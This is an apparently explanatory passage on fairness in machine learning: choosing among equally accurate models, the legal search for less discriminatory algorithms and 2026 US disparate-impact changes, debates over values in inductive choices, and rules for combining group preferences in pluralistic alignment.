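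The researchers also tried a partial lottery, which a hospital could run without that knowledge. It gave three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions and assigned the remaining places by lottery among the patients next in line. In the settings they report, this lowered the share of selected patients who were qualified by at most about 2 percentage points.

*Allocation Multiplicity* points out that, by Creel and Hellman's definition, a model from the Rashomon set can't be arbitrary because it serves the decision-maker's purpose. This explains why an employer may use such a model, but not why it should use the one that rejects Juan instead of the one that rejects Alice. Creel and Hellman say that the employer has no self-interested reason to prefer either. Even a modest moral reason can therefore settle the choice. One such reason, which *Allocation Multiplicity*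 discusses, is that equally qualified people should have an equal chance.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

Another moral reason is to avoid unnecessary harm to a disadvantaged group. In US law, the doctrine of *disparate impact* applies this idea to policies that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. A company can defend such a policy by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, but may still be liable if the plaintiff identifies an alternative that would meet the same need with less disparity.

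Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a company should have to look for less discriminatory alternatives before it uses a model. Other models with about the same accuracy almost always exist, and some of them probably have a smaller disparity. A company can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable effort would have found one of those. The company is also better placed to search, because it already tries many versions of a model during development, while a rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the expertise. Black and colleagues cite the case of the online lender Upstart, where an independent monitor's fairly limited search found models with less disparity and comparable performance.

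The possible improvement depends on how many errors there are to redistribute, so a very accurate model leaves little room for improvement. A model that is fairer on old data may also not be fairer for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a less discriminatory model is computationally intractable in the general case, but argue that this is unlikely to be an obstacle in practice. In some of their tests, randomly generated alternatives reduced disparity on new data without making the company worse off.

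The legal position on disparate impact in the United States changed in 2026. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect in July. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. Two organisations sued over the credit rule in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and the credit rule doesn't change that.

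A lender that knows of two equally accurate models and picks the one that does more harm to a disadvantaged group morally owes people a reason for that choice, whatever the outcome of the lawsuit.

### Are inductive choices value judgements?

Picking the less discriminatory model is openly a value judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether more technical choices, such as preferring small weights, are value judgements too. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that they are. Data alone never support just one general conclusion, so every learning program needs further assumptions. On a traditional view, scientists can limit these to *epistemic values*, such as simplicity and consistency, which are supposed to lead towards the truth. Johnson replies that social values affect which epistemic values people adopt and how they apply them. In one of her examples, trials of a sleeping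 drug ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women ended up taking too much. The trials were simpler because they treated men as typical, but that choice reflected whose health people considered the norm.

Johnson also argues that deciding how much evidence is enough involves values, because it depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A program that detects people can acceptably make more mistakes if it switches on an office light than if it helps a car avoid collisions.

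Sterkenburg thinks the argument from missing evidence reaches its conclusion too quickly. Developers can adopt an assumption because they believe it is true of the subject, as LeCun's team did with images. If the problem is that nothing can ultimately justify reasoning from past to future, social values can't justify it either. But he agrees that real programs always involve some choices that developers can't settle by pursuing truth alone. LeCun's team, for instance, trained their network to reduce squared error partly because gradient descent can't work with a count of mistakes.

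Both agree that values or practical concerns influence real programs, but they disagree about whether truth-seeking reasons can be separated from the rest. According to *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, the ideal of value-free machine learning is "dead and buried", and the remaining problem is to tell legitimate influences from illegitimate ones.

Sterkenburg's distinction is still useful for ties, because different reasons for choosing a solution need different kinds of support. Someone might choose the weights (4, 2) because weights in similar problems have usually been small. That is a belief about the world, which other data could show to be wrong. Someone who predicts 5 for the input (0, 1) to limit the largest possible error is judging which mistakes matter. Someone might also end up with (3.33, 3.33) because they chose Adam for its training speed, which doesn't justify the prediction.

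### Estimating preferences before combining them

Some researchers try to separate factual questions from moral ones when people disagree. Multi-party preference training, as in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, does this by estimating each group's rewards before combining them. The example below, which assumes two groups of equal size, shows how much can depend on how the rewards are combined, even if everyone accepts the estimates.

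| Response | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **5.5** | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 | **24** | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

Maximizing the average selects the response with the most total value, while maximizing the lowest value gives priority to whichever group does worse. Maximizing the product is a compromise between the two. No further data about the groups' preferences could show which rule is right.

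But the two steps are not completely separate. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine each group's values only up to an added constant. If we add 4 to all of group 2's values, the average still chooses A, but the product now also chooses A and the lowest value chooses B. Doubling group 2's original values would make the average choose B. So before developers can apply any of these rules, they have to decide how to compare one group's gains with another's and who belongs to which group. Keeping the steps apart still lets people see the rule, argue about it and replace it without collecting new comparisons.
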